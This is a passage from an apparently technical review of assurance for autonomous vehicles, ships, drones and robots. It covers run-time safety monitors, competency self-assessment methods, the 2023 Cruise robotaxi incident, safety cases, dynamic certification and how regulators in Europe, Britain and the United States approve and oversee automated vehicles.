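| Looks ahead for driving dangers only | 48% | 0% | 2.8 |
| ORCA, a collision-avoidance method | 40% | 0% | 49.6 |
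| Simplex baseline | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Looks ahead for driving dangers and mission failure | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The margins of error on the completion rates are 8 or 9 percentage points, so the improvement to 73 per cent is clear. The Simplex monitor had no information about checkpoints or fuel, which makes its result less surprising. The fairer comparison is with the monitor that checked the mission rules without looking ahead, which detected many problems but often too late to save the mission.

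The mission completion rate rose from 52 per cent when the monitor predicted one step ahead to 72 per cent with four steps, while eight added almost nothing. Predicting further ahead might also lead the monitor to reject more good commands. With no faults inserted, it rejected 1 per cent of good commands at one step, 11 per cent at six and 2 per cent at eight. This irregular pattern may be due to chance, since the reported averages suggest that the test used only about six runs per setting.

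The new monitor still failed in 30 runs. In all 30, the car had started its fallback of slowing down and keeping to the lane, but this was not enough. Of these runs, 24 involved a failure of basic driving safety and 21 had dense traffic. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the main weakness was the car's limited ability to recover, although detection was late or absent in 9 of the failed runs.

The experiment tested faulty commands in familiar surroundings. Its designers chose the types of fault and gave the monitor the rules that those faults would break, so the results provide little evidence of how the monitor would perform in an unanticipated environment.

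### Adapting a ship's controller outside its ODD

*Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) addresses conditions outside the ODD. Its method, SAVE, represents the world of an autonomous ship as 18 situations (3 × 3 × 2). Each is defined by how many vessels of each of two types are nearby (none, few or many) and whether a collision could happen soon.

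Before deployment, engineers use test data to estimate the probability of moving from each situation to every other one or to a failure. These probabilities form a Markov chain, and a program called a model checker uses it to calculate the chance of failure within the next 50 situations. Once the ship is in service, SAVE updates the probabilities based on what happens. If the predicted chance of failure exceeds a limit, SAVE finds the most dangerous situation and changes the model so that the ship stops there, which in practice would mean a crash stop. SAVE then recalculates the risk and repeats the process until the limits hold or it has blocked too many situations.

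In a simplified simulation, Vázquez and colleagues randomly changed the probabilities to represent conditions outside the ODD, such as faster vessels. They examined 20 variants in which the ship violated a safety requirement. When allowed to block up to four situations, SAVE found a controller that met the requirements in 14 of them. A fixed controller necessarily failed in all 20, because the comparison included only variants in which a violation had already occurred.

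The word "guaranteed" in the title needs some qualification. Over 50 situations, the probability of having too little time to avoid a collision had to stay below 0.99, and the probability of a near-catastrophic approach below 0.95. If the risk is the same in every situation, the second limit allows up to a 5.8 per cent chance of a near-catastrophic approach in each one, which no port would accept. The method could use much stricter limits, but these results do not show how often it would then succeed.

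The guarantee also applies only to the model. Blocking a dangerous situation removes the predicted risk from it, because the simulated ship can no longer move from there to a failure, but a real ship takes time to stop, and another vessel may hit it. SAVE also needs to observe enough events to update its probabilities. If faster traffic raises the chance of a near miss from 1 to 5 per cent per encounter, the ship should expect only one near miss in its next 20 encounters, which is hardly enough to detect the change.

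SAVE can therefore adapt when familiar situations become more or less frequent. Engineers still have to specify the situations and types of failure in advance, so a ship that could run aground on a new sandbank would need a different model.

### What run-time assurance inherits from design time

ASTM describes run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, which is true for the primary controller. But the standard also says that designers set the safety limits and switching thresholds during design. They also validate the backup before deployment. Ruchkin and colleagues make a similar objection to advanced monitors that predict danger, because these monitors rely on the same models of motion and perception that engineers are trying to validate.

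A small monitor with few assumptions is much easier to validate than a large neural network. The robotaxi's monitor needs the distance to the obstacle, the car's speed, the available deceleration and the delay before the brakes act. Engineers can write down and test each of these, but nobody can do the same for a network with millions of parameters.

This can greatly reduce the amount of testing. Suppose the primary controller gives a dangerous command once every 100,000 miles, and the monitor and backup fail to correct 1 in 1,000 of these. The car then has one uncorrected dangerous command every 100 million miles. Testers would need about 300 million miles without such a command to support that figure directly with 95 per cent confidence. Testing the parts separately takes only about 300,000 miles without a dangerous command from the primary controller, and about 3,000 successful emergency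 stops by the monitor and backup.

Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the backup works as well when the primary controller fails as it did in the tests. Snow can cause the controller to issue dangerous commands and can lengthen the braking distance. If half the dangerous commands come on snow, and the backup fails in half of those cases, the car has an uncorrected dangerous command about every 400,000 miles, roughly 250 times as often as the calculation predicted, even though the test results on dry roads were correct.

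A shared sensor causes the same problem. If the monitor gets its distances from the perception software that failed to detect the lorry, it will not detect the lorry either. A separate radar for the monitor would help, though heavy snow might affect both.

The reply therefore holds for surprises that lead to a danger engineers have already defined. A stopping-distance monitor works equally well whether the primary controller fails to respond to a lorry because of its paint, a software bug or a cyberattack, as long as the monitor gets accurate measurements. It doesn't protect against deep water unless someone has added a rule about water. Run-time assurance shifts some of the work from listing causes to listing dangers, which is an improvement because there are far fewer dangers than causes.

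### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

A fallback relies on its own assumptions about the environment, and these may be false when the system needs it. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

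In a recall report to NHTSA that November, Cruise explained that its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision. The software therefore commanded the car to leave the traffic lane instead of staying where it was. The recall covered 950 vehicles.

Pulling over is normally a good fallback, because a car that stops in traffic can cause another crash or block an ambulance, as some robotaxis did in the San Francisco blackout. But it is safe only if the space around and beneath the car is clear. That space is almost always clear in ordinary driving, so testers could trigger the manoeuvre thousands of times without finding anything wrong. It is much less likely to be clear just after the car has hit a pedestrian. Testers need to try a fallback in the conditions that would trigger it, including the aftermath of a crash.

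Auto GCAS has explicit rules about when it must not start its recovery, such as during aerial refuelling, when another aircraft is very close, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The designers also considered false readings from the navigation unit, which could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. A comparable rule for a robotaxi would forbid it to move after a collision until it had established that nobody was underneath.

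Cruise said that its updated software would have kept the car stationary in the October crash. Staying still would have been right in that crash, but a car that has hit something on a railway crossing may have to move before a train comes. Its software would need to tell the two cases apart using sensors that the collision may have damaged, or a remote operator would have to decide from those sensors' images.

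## Systems that assess their own competence and report it to the operator

A run-time monitor acts when a machine is already close to danger, but operators often have to make decisions much earlier, such as whether to send a drone out in a rising wind or let a delivery robot take a snowy route. Some systems support these decisions by estimating whether they can do the task and reporting the estimate to the operator. Engineers call this competency self-assessment.

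### Competence, confidence scores and trust

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) defines a machine's competencies as the skills and behaviours that an evaluator expects from it if it is to carry out tasks to a desired standard. Competence therefore depends on the standard desired, so a delivery robot that takes 40 minutes to cross town may be competent to deliver books but not ice cream.

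A classifier's confidence score is much narrower than a competency self-assessment. It measures how strongly the classifier favours a label for one input, such as "kerb" for part of a camera image. A robot can label every kerb on its route correctly, with high confidence, and still run out of battery halfway. A competency self-assessment concerns the outcome of the whole task, so it also has to account for the battery, the route and the deadline.

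An operator's trust is their willingness to rely on the machine, and it may not match the machine's competence. Israelsen and colleagues point out that people are good at judging what another person can do from a little of that person's behaviour, but that this habit misleads them about machines, which succeed and fail in very different ways from people. A report of the machine's competence is meant to raise the operator's trust when it is too low and lower it when it is too high.

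### The factors in machine self-confidence

The best-developed method is factorized machine self-confidence (FaMSeC), which researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder began publishing in 2016. It divides a system's assessment of its own competence into five factors.

| Factor | What it measures | Example of a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | How far the predicted results exceed or miss the operator's requirement | Most simulated trips end after the deadline |
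| Solver quality | How good the robot's plan is compared with that of a trusted planner | The onboard computer finds only a long detour |
| Model validity | How well the robot's model of the world matches reality | The model contains no snow |
| Task interpretation | Whether the software has translated the command as the user intended | "Past the park" becomes a route through the park |
| Past experience | How earlier results on similar tasks compared with expectations | Four of the last five snowy trips were late |

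Solver quality matters because a small onboard computer may not have time to find the best plan. Engineers run a slow, trusted planner on many example tasks and train a statistical model to predict its results. When the robot gets a new task, its software compares its plan with the model's prediction. If the trusted planner would probably find a 20-minute route and the robot has found a 30-minute one, the solver quality score is low. The operator then knows that the task may be feasible even though this plan is poor.

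Outcome assessment and solver quality are the factors researchers have worked out in the most detail. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) explain in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* that both calculations treat the other factors as ideal, as if the model described the task perfectly. This assumption is a serious limitation in an unanticipated environment, where the model is the part most likely to be wrong.

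### Turning simulated missions into a score

Early versions of outcome assessment used the total reward, a number that the planning software tries to maximize. An operator had to state the lowest acceptable reward, a figure that means little to anyone who did not write the software. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) instead uses generalized outcome assessment, which works with results the operator cares about.

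1. The operator chooses a result and a minimum, such as visiting at least three of six targets.
2. The software simulates the mission many times in a world model, a program that predicts how the drone and its surroundings change after each action.
3. It sorts the results into classes and numbers them so that a higher number z is always better. For the time to reach a target, the order is reversed, because sooner is better.
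4. It adds up how far the successful missions exceed the required class z\* (U) and how far the others fall short (L).
5. It combines the two sums into a score between −1 and 1 and translates this into words, from "very bad" to "very good".

If P(z) is the share of simulated missions in class z, the formulas are

U = Σ (z − z\* + 1) P(z), over all z ≥ z\*

L = Σ (z\* − z) P(z), over all z ≤ z\*

score = (U − L) / (U + L)

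The 1 in the first formula gives some credit to missions that only just meet the requirement.

Suppose the software simulates 25 flights. The drone visits three targets on ten of them and four on another five, so U is 1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.2, or 0.8. The score then depends on how badly the other ten flights go.

| Targets visited on the ten unsuccessful flights | L | Score | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two on every flight | 0.4 | 0.33 | Good |
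| Two on five flights and one on the other five | 0.6 | 0.14 | Fair |
| None | 1.2 | −0.20 | Bad |

The drone meets the requirement on 60 per cent of flights in every row. Including the margin is sensible if missing one target is a nuisance and missing all of them means the drone crashed. But an operator for whom two targets are as useless as none needs to know the percentage, and cannot work it out from the word "good". The software has already calculated the percentage, so it could easily display it beside the word.

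### A surveillance drone in calm air and wind

Conlon and colleagues tried this on a simulated fixed-wing drone with a 2.6-metre wingspan. They collected 40,000 one-minute flights in which the drone took random actions, and trained a neural network on them to predict its movements. A planner used the network to choose the drone's actions every second.

The drone had 60 seconds to visit as many of the six targets as it could, and passing within 25 metres of one counted as a visit. The researchers simulated 25 missions in calm air and 25 in a constant wind of about 7 metres per second.

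| Result | Calm: average (standard deviation) | Wind: average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery remaining | 52% (23) | 27% (23) |
| Time to first target | 17 s (4) | 16 s (8) |
| Targets visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) |

When asked whether the drone would visit at least three targets, the software would report "very good" confidence in calm air and an even chance in wind. For four targets, it would report "very bad" confidence in both conditions. For finishing with at least 40 per cent of the battery, it would report "very good" confidence in calm air and "very bad" in wind.

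These battery reports sound more certain than they should, because an operator who hears "very good" may well expect better odds than 7 in 10. If the remaining charge followed a normal distribution, about 30 per cent of the calm flights would have ended with less than 40 per cent charge, and nearly 30 per cent of the windy ones with more. The formula would then give scores of roughly 0.6 and −0.6, which match the reported labels.

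Small samples add to the problem. In calm air, the score for visiting three targets was 1.0, the highest possible. But even 25 successes in 25 flights would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 11 per cent.

The study does not establish how well the scores predict success. Conlon and colleagues calculated the scores from simulated flights and did not compare them with the results of separate flights, real or simulated. The scores summarize those simulations sensibly, indicating less confidence when results are worse or more varied. To find out whether operators can rely on the scores, testers would have to fly many missions with the same score and count how many met the requirement.

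Simulating the flights took 46.7 seconds on a laptop, while calculating the scores took less than a thousandth of a second. An operator can probably wait that long before take-off. In the air, the drone would have flown more than three-quarters of its one-minute mission before the new report was ready. Conlon and colleagues note that a fixed-wing aircraft, unlike a ground robot, cannot stop while it reassesses.

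### Reassessing when predictions fail

A report made before departure goes out of date when conditions change, but repeating the simulations every second would take far too much computing. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) therefore run a quick check continuously and repeat the full assessment only when the check fails.

The check compares what the robot observes with what the world model predicted for that moment. It uses the surprise index, which is the total probability of all observations that are less likely under the model than the actual one. Suppose the model predicts that a robot will be 10 metres along its path, with a normally distributed error and a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the robot is at 7.5 metres, the error is 2.5 standard deviations and the index is about 0.01. That is below a threshold of 0.05, so the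 software runs a new set of simulations from the robot's current position.

Conlon and colleagues simulated a delivery robot that chose between three destinations while avoiding craters and patches of dust, with 100 attempts per condition. When the obstacles stayed in place, a robot that reassessed its competence during the trip did no better than one that assessed it only at the start, but when the obstacles moved, the robot that reassessed made significantly more deliveries. In a second experiment, its confidence also rose when obstacles disappeared, so an operator can then leave it to work alone.

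*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* reports tests of the method on a real wheeled robot in a laboratory. The researchers put sandbags or a cardboard box in the robot's path. The check responded strongly when the world model did not include these obstacles, and much less when the researchers had added the sandbags to the model. In related simulations, each check took 0.003 seconds and each full reassessment took about 46 seconds. A robotaxi at 50 kilometres per hour would travel about 640 metres during one full reassessment.

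A higher threshold makes the software reassess more often, which makes its reports more accurate but increases the computing time. Even with a perfect model, the software would reassess often. With a threshold of 0.05, each correct prediction has a 5 per cent chance of failing the check. If the software checks three independent quantities every second, at least one will fail about once every seven seconds.

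In the simulations, the researchers treated every prediction as uncertain by at least about a metre, which would prevent many of these false alarms. But the software then reacts only once the robot is about 2 metres from its predicted position, which may be fine on an open field but is a large error on a pavement.

The researchers also ran ten demonstrations with a person supervising. When a box blocked its path, the robot stopped, reassessed and reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor steered it around the box and handed back control, and after another reassessment the robot reported "very good confidence" and finished the route. The supervisor was the paper's first author, so the demonstrations are weak evidence of how an ordinary operator would respond.

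### Whether the reports improve people's decisions

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) recruited 155 people online to get a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters. Participants could steer the robot, let it drive itself or abort the mission. They began each task with five bonus points and lost all five if the robot fell into a crater, three if they aborted, and a tenth of a point for every step they steered by hand. On some tasks, they first saw a message such as "the green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal".

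Participants had significantly fewer failures with reports based on real simulations than with no report. The researchers give the effect size as a Cramér's V of 0.22, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. However, V is the square root of χ² divided by the number of tasks, and their figures (χ² = 19.8, 904 tasks) give about 0.15. Both values are modest, and whether the robot drove well or badly had a larger effect, at 0.35. Each person did about eight tasks, and the test appears to treat these as independent, which tends to make a result look more certain than it is.

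Participants aborted more missions when they saw a report. Aborting a hopeless mission saves two points, but people who gave up too easily would also have fewer failures, so a lower failure rate alone does not mean that more robots reached the goal.

The reports barely changed how much participants said they trusted the robot. Ratings of its capability and reliability rose slightly, but not significantly (p = 0.06 and 0.25), whereas a better driver raised both by about one standard deviation. A truthful report should lower trust in a robot that is about to fail, so the reports should be judged by whether they improve decisions rather than whether they raise trust ratings.

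Israelsen and Ahmed summarize a larger study in which 255 people each made 40 decisions about whether to dispatch an autonomous delivery truck that had to avoid a motorcycle gang. Reports of outcome assessment, solver quality or both strongly improved participants' scores and had a weaker positive effect on their stated trust. The reports barely affected how long people took to decide. The summary does not give the sizes of these effects.

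Both studies suggest that people can use an accurate report, at least in a simple game. They provide much less evidence about inaccurate reports. Conlon and colleagues gave some participants randomly chosen reports, to imitate a robot that is bad at assessing itself, but excluded those results when testing whether reports reduced failures. An operator in an unanticipated environment may likewise receive a confident report that has little to do with the robot's actual chances of success.

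### Checking the robot's assumptions

In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues predict a robot's success from its earlier runs rather than by simulating its future. Engineers list the assumptions behind the robot's decision software, such as that camera images are up to date, obstacles are stationary and the wheels drive straight. They write a small program to check each assumption, and others to calculate measures of progress, such as average speed and the share of the distance covered.

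The software then looks for past runs with similar readings. For each one, it calculates how much longer the robot took than planned, and applies the same ratio to the rest of the current trip. If the robot has driven for t seconds, the plan predicts another C seconds, and the ratio is η, the predicted total time is

t + C × η

Suppose a robot has driven for 60 seconds, has 100 seconds left according to its plan, and must finish within 220 seconds in total. In three past runs, all equally similar to this one, the ratios of actual to planned remaining time were 1.1, 1.5 and 2.6, which give total times of 170, 210 and 320 seconds. Two of the three meet the deadline, so the software reports a 67 per cent chance of success.

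Cao and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots navigating mazes and on a real robot arm arranging nine blocks on a table. In all three tasks, the method could distinguish runs that would succeed from those that would fail halfway through the time allowed. It could make this distinction much earlier for the arm and one of the simulated robots, because an overhead camera showed the whole workspace from the start. The other robot could sense only the cells around it, so the checks revealed little until it moved.

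Assumption checks and progress checks have different strengths. When the researchers suddenly added noise to a robot's camera images, the assumption checks lowered the predicted chance of success at once, while the progress checks took a long time to react because the robot had been doing well. When a person kept moving the blocks away from the robot arm, the assumption checks predicted success because the program that should have detected moving objects did not work properly. The progress checks indicated probable failure within 30 to 40 seconds because the arm was making no progress.

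The method requires a lot of programming. For one of the simulated robots, the decision software took about 1,100 lines of code and the self-assessment more than 2,700. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that engineers could instead put this effort into making the robot better at its task. They found that several smaller sets of checks worked well on their own once the robot was 10 per cent of the way through its mission, so a company may not need every check.

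### Asking a person about an unfamiliar place

A robot from TNO, a Dutch research organization, gets its information about competence from people. Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020), in *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, use a neural network to turn each camera image into a list of numbers. The software then measures the distance D to the most similar place it has recorded and estimates the probability that the current place is known as

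P(known) = exp(−D² / S²)

The constant S sets how quickly familiarity falls with distance. The researchers chose it using a large collection of photographs, so that a typical photograph and its closest match have a probability of 0.5. At a distance of 2S, the probability is about 0.02.

If the probability is too low, the robot asks a person whether it is competent there and stores the answer. Like other out-of-distribution detectors, the software detects only that an image is unusual, and the person tells it what that means for the task.

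Burghouts and colleagues demonstrated this on the task of finding people in images that another robot had recorded in an office building. When asked, the human confirmed that the robot was competent in the corridors, where people stood upright in plain view, but said it was not competent in a laboratory, where desks and chairs hid many of them. On a second trip, the software recognized both places and did not need to query the human again.

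The approach is simple and needs no simulator, but it depends on good answers. A person can easily judge the robot's competence when they can see it overlooking people at their desks, but can only guess whether its wheels will grip on ice if they have never seen it there. The robot also reuses answers in similar-looking places, so it might apply a judgement about a dry corridor to one with a freshly mopped floor. A company with few remote staff could not answer questions about every new street. Burghouts and colleagues had not yet tested the system with users.

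### When the world model leaves out what matters

Self-assessment is most valuable in conditions that nobody anticipated, but it is also most likely to be wrong there. Suppose a delivery robot has 20 minutes to cover 1,000 metres. Its world model contains only dry pavement, on which it drives at 1 metre per second, so every trip it simulates before leaving takes about 17 minutes, and it reports its competence as "very good". But today there is packed snow, on which it manages only 0.7 metres per second, so the trip will take almost 24 minutes. Running a million simulations instead of 25 would not help, because none of them would contain snow.

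The event-triggered method detects the problem quickly. If the model's predictions have a standard deviation of 1 metre, the robot is far enough behind to fail the check after about seven seconds. But the software then repeats its simulations with the same model, in which the rest of the route is still dry. After t seconds, the robot has covered 0.7t metres, so the new predicted arrival time in seconds is

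t + (1,000 − 0.7t) = 1,000 + 0.3t

This exceeds the 1,200-second deadline only when t reaches about 667, so every reassessment in the first 11 minutes predicts that the robot will be on time.

To do better, the software has to add the missing factor to its model. The laboratory robot could do this because the researchers had put coded tags on the box and the sandbags so that its camera could identify them. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* acknowledges that this is harder outside the laboratory, where radar, for example, may detect an object without revealing whether it is cardboard or concrete. It suggests that the supervisor could supply such missing information. The demonstration's screen also displayed the result of the prediction check next to the confidence report, so an operator who saw "very good" confidence beside a failed check would at least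 have a reason to doubt the report.

Strong wind can be harder to detect than snow. If a drone's autopilot uses more thrust to hold its course, the drone's position matches the predictions while its battery drains much faster than expected. The laboratory robot's check covered only position, so on this drone it would find nothing wrong until the battery was nearly empty, unless the designers had thought to include battery charge.

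Assumption-alignment tracking would probably do well on the snowy pavement. Its progress checks would record that the robot was slow, and if past runs included similar delays for any reason, the software could predict the late arrival within minutes without any information about snow. But the method can fail when conditions are worse than anything in its records. Cao and colleagues gave a simulated robot a wheel fault at least twice as severe as any in its training runs, which made it drive in circles. The checks detected violated assumptions immediately, but the software continued to predict success for a long time.

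The formula helps explain this because the software always uses the most similar past runs, however different they are from the current one, and scales their weights to add up to 1. When a fault was severe, the most similar runs were probably ones with milder faults, in which the robot had reached its goal. Cao and colleagues suggest that future versions should consider whether conditions fall within the robot's experience. TNO's robot already checks this, but only with camera images, which may not show a strong wind.

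Recent work has not solved this problem. The 2025 drone study covered two constant winds and did not test the reports in wind missing from the model. Conlon and colleagues warn that a change in the weather could invalidate a report made before take-off, and they leave faster updates during flight to future work. In the August 2025 version of their paper, Israelsen and colleagues still give full calculations only for outcome assessment and solver quality, and they note that it is generally hard to tell whether a competency assessment is correct. The SAVE method for ships updates its model in service, but it is still limited to situations that engineers have listed.

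An easier improvement would be to let the software report "unknown". If the prediction check keeps failing after a reassessment, or if the closest past run is very different from the current one, the system could withhold its score and show the operator which reading is out of range. The operator would then see that the drone's battery was draining at twice the expected rate and could call the drone back. Engineers would still have to choose how large a mismatch triggers the report, and a low threshold would flag many harmless cases.

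## Approval that continues after deployment

A regulator's approval of a robotaxi depends on assumptions that can become false while the approval remains in force. The fleet may outgrow its support staff, or an update may change how the cars respond to buses. A regulator can require a written argument for the car's safety, have the company check that argument's assumptions while the cars are in service, and change the permitted uses if one proves false.

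Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on three workshops, that assurance is "context-dependent and not once and for all". They want a system's safety argument to adapt as its surroundings change, in a way that all stakeholders can follow.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, with claims about the system, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. The claim "The robotaxi is safe at dark traffic signals" is too vague to test directly, so engineers divide it into narrower claims until they have evidence for each. Any claim they assert without justification becomes an assumption.

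Dividing a safety claim into smaller claims requires a justification, called a side claim. Suppose engineers divide safety at dark traffic signals into recognizing the signal and stopping before the junction. The side claim is that these two are enough, which is false because the car also has to cross the junction without blocking anyone.

Bloomfield and colleagues also ask engineers to record defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a video of a robotaxi stranded in a dark junction. An undercutting defeater casts doubt only on the support for the claim. For example, a track test with one car may be accurate but provide no evidence about hundreds of cars requesting help at once.

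UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products from the American organization UL, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. UL first published it in 2020 and issued a third edition in 2023. The standard requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show when a claim in the safety case may no longer be true. It also lists many things the safety case should consider, but sets no minimum test distance or maximum crash rate. This flexibility suits machines as different as robotaxis and delivery robots, but the result depends heavily on how demanding the assessor is.

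### A safety case for dark traffic signals

The hypothetical company from the staffing example has 2,500 robotaxis and 70 remote agents. In its safety case, it might claim that when traffic signals go dark, its cars cause no unreasonable risk and do not block junctions. Part of the argument could look like this.

| Claim | Evidence before deployment | Assumption | Indicator of a false assumption |
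|---|---|---|---|
| The car recognizes a dark signal | 3,000 recorded approaches without a miss | The car's map includes every signal | A car fails to slow down for a dark signal |
| An agent answers the car's request within a minute | Six months of request records | An outage affects at most 160 cars at once | More than 160 cars are driving in one city |
| A car without an answer waits outside the junction | 300 track tests with the connection cut | There is room to wait there | A car stands in a junction for more than 30 seconds |
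| Other drivers take turns with the car | Video of 500 crossings in small outages | Drivers behave the same way in large outages | Cars brake hard more often than in the video |

The limit of 160 cars comes from the figures in the staffing example: 140 answers a minute, half a minute per answer, and 2 minutes of driving between requests in an outage or 30 elsewhere. If x cars are in the outage, the agents reach their limit when

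x / 2.5 + (2,500 − x) / 30.5 = 140

which gives an x of about 158. With 800 cars in one city, the indicator would be far above its threshold on an ordinary day. The company would not need a blackout to discover that its assumption was false.

The other three indicators respond only after something has gone wrong on the street, but some can detect problems whose causes nobody anticipated. A car stopped in a junction triggers the third indicator whether the cause is a lost connection, a software fault or another robotaxi in its way.

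The table still needs a claim and an indicator for calls from the fire service, which were a problem in the San Francisco blackout. The company also has to decide in advance what it will do when an indicator crosses its threshold, such as hiring agents or running fewer cars in the city. Otherwise, managers may just raise the threshold.

### Changing the permitted uses as evidence arrives

In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) propose that regulators approve specific uses in specific contexts and keep revising the list. For example, a drone might first get permission to deliver parcels in a suburb, and later in a city centre. Regulators can also withdraw an approval, and revisions can lead engineers to change the design.

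Certification begins with a model of the system's components, the contexts in which it should work, what counts as success in each, and the variations it must tolerate. Testing has three stages, and engineers can return to an earlier one whenever they learn something that changes the model.

1. In early-phase testing, engineers check the software in a laboratory and use the model to look for problems, sometimes before they have built the machine.
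2. In transitional testing, they operate it under close control in real surroundings and deliberately look for situations in which it fails.
3. In confirmatory testing, people use it within the permitted pairs while engineers monitor it closely. They gradually reduce the monitoring if it performs well.

The last stage can also reveal that a machine is working as designed but doing the wrong thing, as when a delivery robot cuts through a flower bed.

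Bakirtzis and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated drone that shares an area with a delivery robot. If the drone loses its connection, it lands where it is, and an incident occurs if it is on the ground in the same place as the robot. At each step, the drone loses its connection with probability p₁. Once on the ground, it regains the connection with probability p₂. A computer program finds the flight plan with the best chance of delivering the parcel without an incident.

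At first, the designer may assume that p₁ and p₂ are equal, since both depend on signal strength. Under this assumption, the drone succeeds at least about 93 per cent of the time. If later tests show that the two differ, the designer has to repeat the analysis.

A simple calculation shows why the assumption matters. Over a long period, the drone must land as often as it takes off, so the share of time it spends on the ground is

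p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

If the two probabilities are equal, the drone spends half its time on the ground, however good or bad the signal is. In a suburb where p₁ is 0.05 and p₂ is 0.5, it would actually spend 9 per cent of its time on the ground. In a city where p₁ is 0.3 and p₂ is 0.1, it would spend 75 per cent, and the robot would have many more chances to run into it.

A regulator could therefore permit flights only where p₁ is at most 0.15. The suburb would qualify, but the city would need better signal coverage or a drone with a better radio. The drone could also wait on flat roofs and cross the streets only when it is safe. In the model, this works for any values of p₁ and p₂, but the drone may have to wait a very long time for the robot to move, so the designer has to add the battery, which the original model left out.

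This is a sensible way to use evidence, but the example has only one drone and one robot on a small grid, so it does not show that regulators could manage thousands of permitted pairs for a real fleet. Regulators would also have to decide how finely to divide the contexts. "City streets" is too broad if a car handles them well except around school buses, but a separate permission for each junction would be unworkable.

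Dynamic certification also suits AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by operating other software. The criteria for releasing an agent should depend on how independently it acts, what it can do and how sensitive its domain is. An agent that drafts replies for a person to approve needs less evidence before release than one that makes payments by itself. An agent's developers should also decide in advance what would make them restrict or withdraw it.

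### A machine that checks its own certificate

Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, propose that the machine check whether it is still within the limits of its certification. They call this self-certification, although the machine does not approve itself. If it leaves those limits or is about to, its software searches for a safe response, such as landing. This check differs from competency self-assessment, which estimates whether a machine can do a task, because a drone might be able to fly a route that its certificate does not cover.

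The software compares a safety model, which contains the requirements and assumptions from the certification process, with a self model, which describes the machine's parts and how they should behave. For example, if a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the software can infer that it is faulty. A sensor that reports on time but gives wrong readings is often harder to detect.

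In their main example, a drone must send its flight status to its operator at least once a second. The self model states that

antenna works ⇔ drone can send AND drone can receive

When the drone detects damage to its antenna, the monitor infers that the drone can no longer send its status. The rule supports only the weaker conclusion that the drone has lost the ability to send, to receive, or both. Fisher and colleagues allow for this in the next step, where the software may determine that only receiving has failed and let the flight continue. A simpler program that acted on the first inference would make an unnecessary emergency landing in that case.

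The designers of this approach had not yet built it into a deployed machine when they proposed it. They expected engineers to write the first monitors by hand, because extracting assumptions automatically from long, informal safety documents would be very difficult.

A single machine cannot detect when some assumptions stop being true. A robotaxi cannot detect that its city now has more than 160 others unless the company tells it. It also cannot tell whether accident investigators have found a defect in another car. Onboard checks are therefore most useful for local conditions, such as a damaged antenna or heavy rain, while the company and the regulator have to monitor the fleet.

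It seems reasonable to let a machine narrow its own permission but never widen it. If a drone wrongly calculates that its certificate no longer applies, its owner loses a flight, whereas wrongly extending the certificate to a new city would expose people there to a risk that no one has approved.

### What regulators require before and after release

European and American rules differ most in what must happen before a car goes into service.

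| Rule | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping | An approval authority audits the maker's safety processes, examines its evidence and has the car tested | The maker monitors the cars and reports critical incidents |
| Draft UN regulation on automated driving systems | An authority assesses the safety case and safety management, and tests the system | The maker monitors the system and reports safety problems |
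| EU Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles | An authority assesses the design and safety management, and tests the vehicle | The maker reports on safety in service and corrects problems |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The government authorizes vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally | The government can demand information, impose fines, and change or withdraw the authorization |
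| US federal law | The maker certifies that the vehicle meets federal standards; no agency approves the driving software | Companies report certain crashes, and NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls |
| California's rules | The state issues permits for testing and for public use | The state can restrict, suspend or withdraw a permit |

Regulation 157 and the EU regulation are in force. The UN's forum for vehicle rules planned to vote on the broader regulation in June 2026, and the final text may differ from the draft. Britain's act became law in May 2024, but its main authorization scheme depends on further regulations. The government planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and aimed to have the main scheme working in the second half of 2027.

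EU approval alone does not let a company run a robotaxi service, because member states can still regulate traffic and transport services. In the United States, states impose some of the checks before deployment that federal law lacks. California requires companies to describe the operational design domain (ODD) for which they seek a permit and to get approval before expanding it. Federal law can therefore allow a company to put its cars on the road while the company still needs the state's permission to carry passengers.

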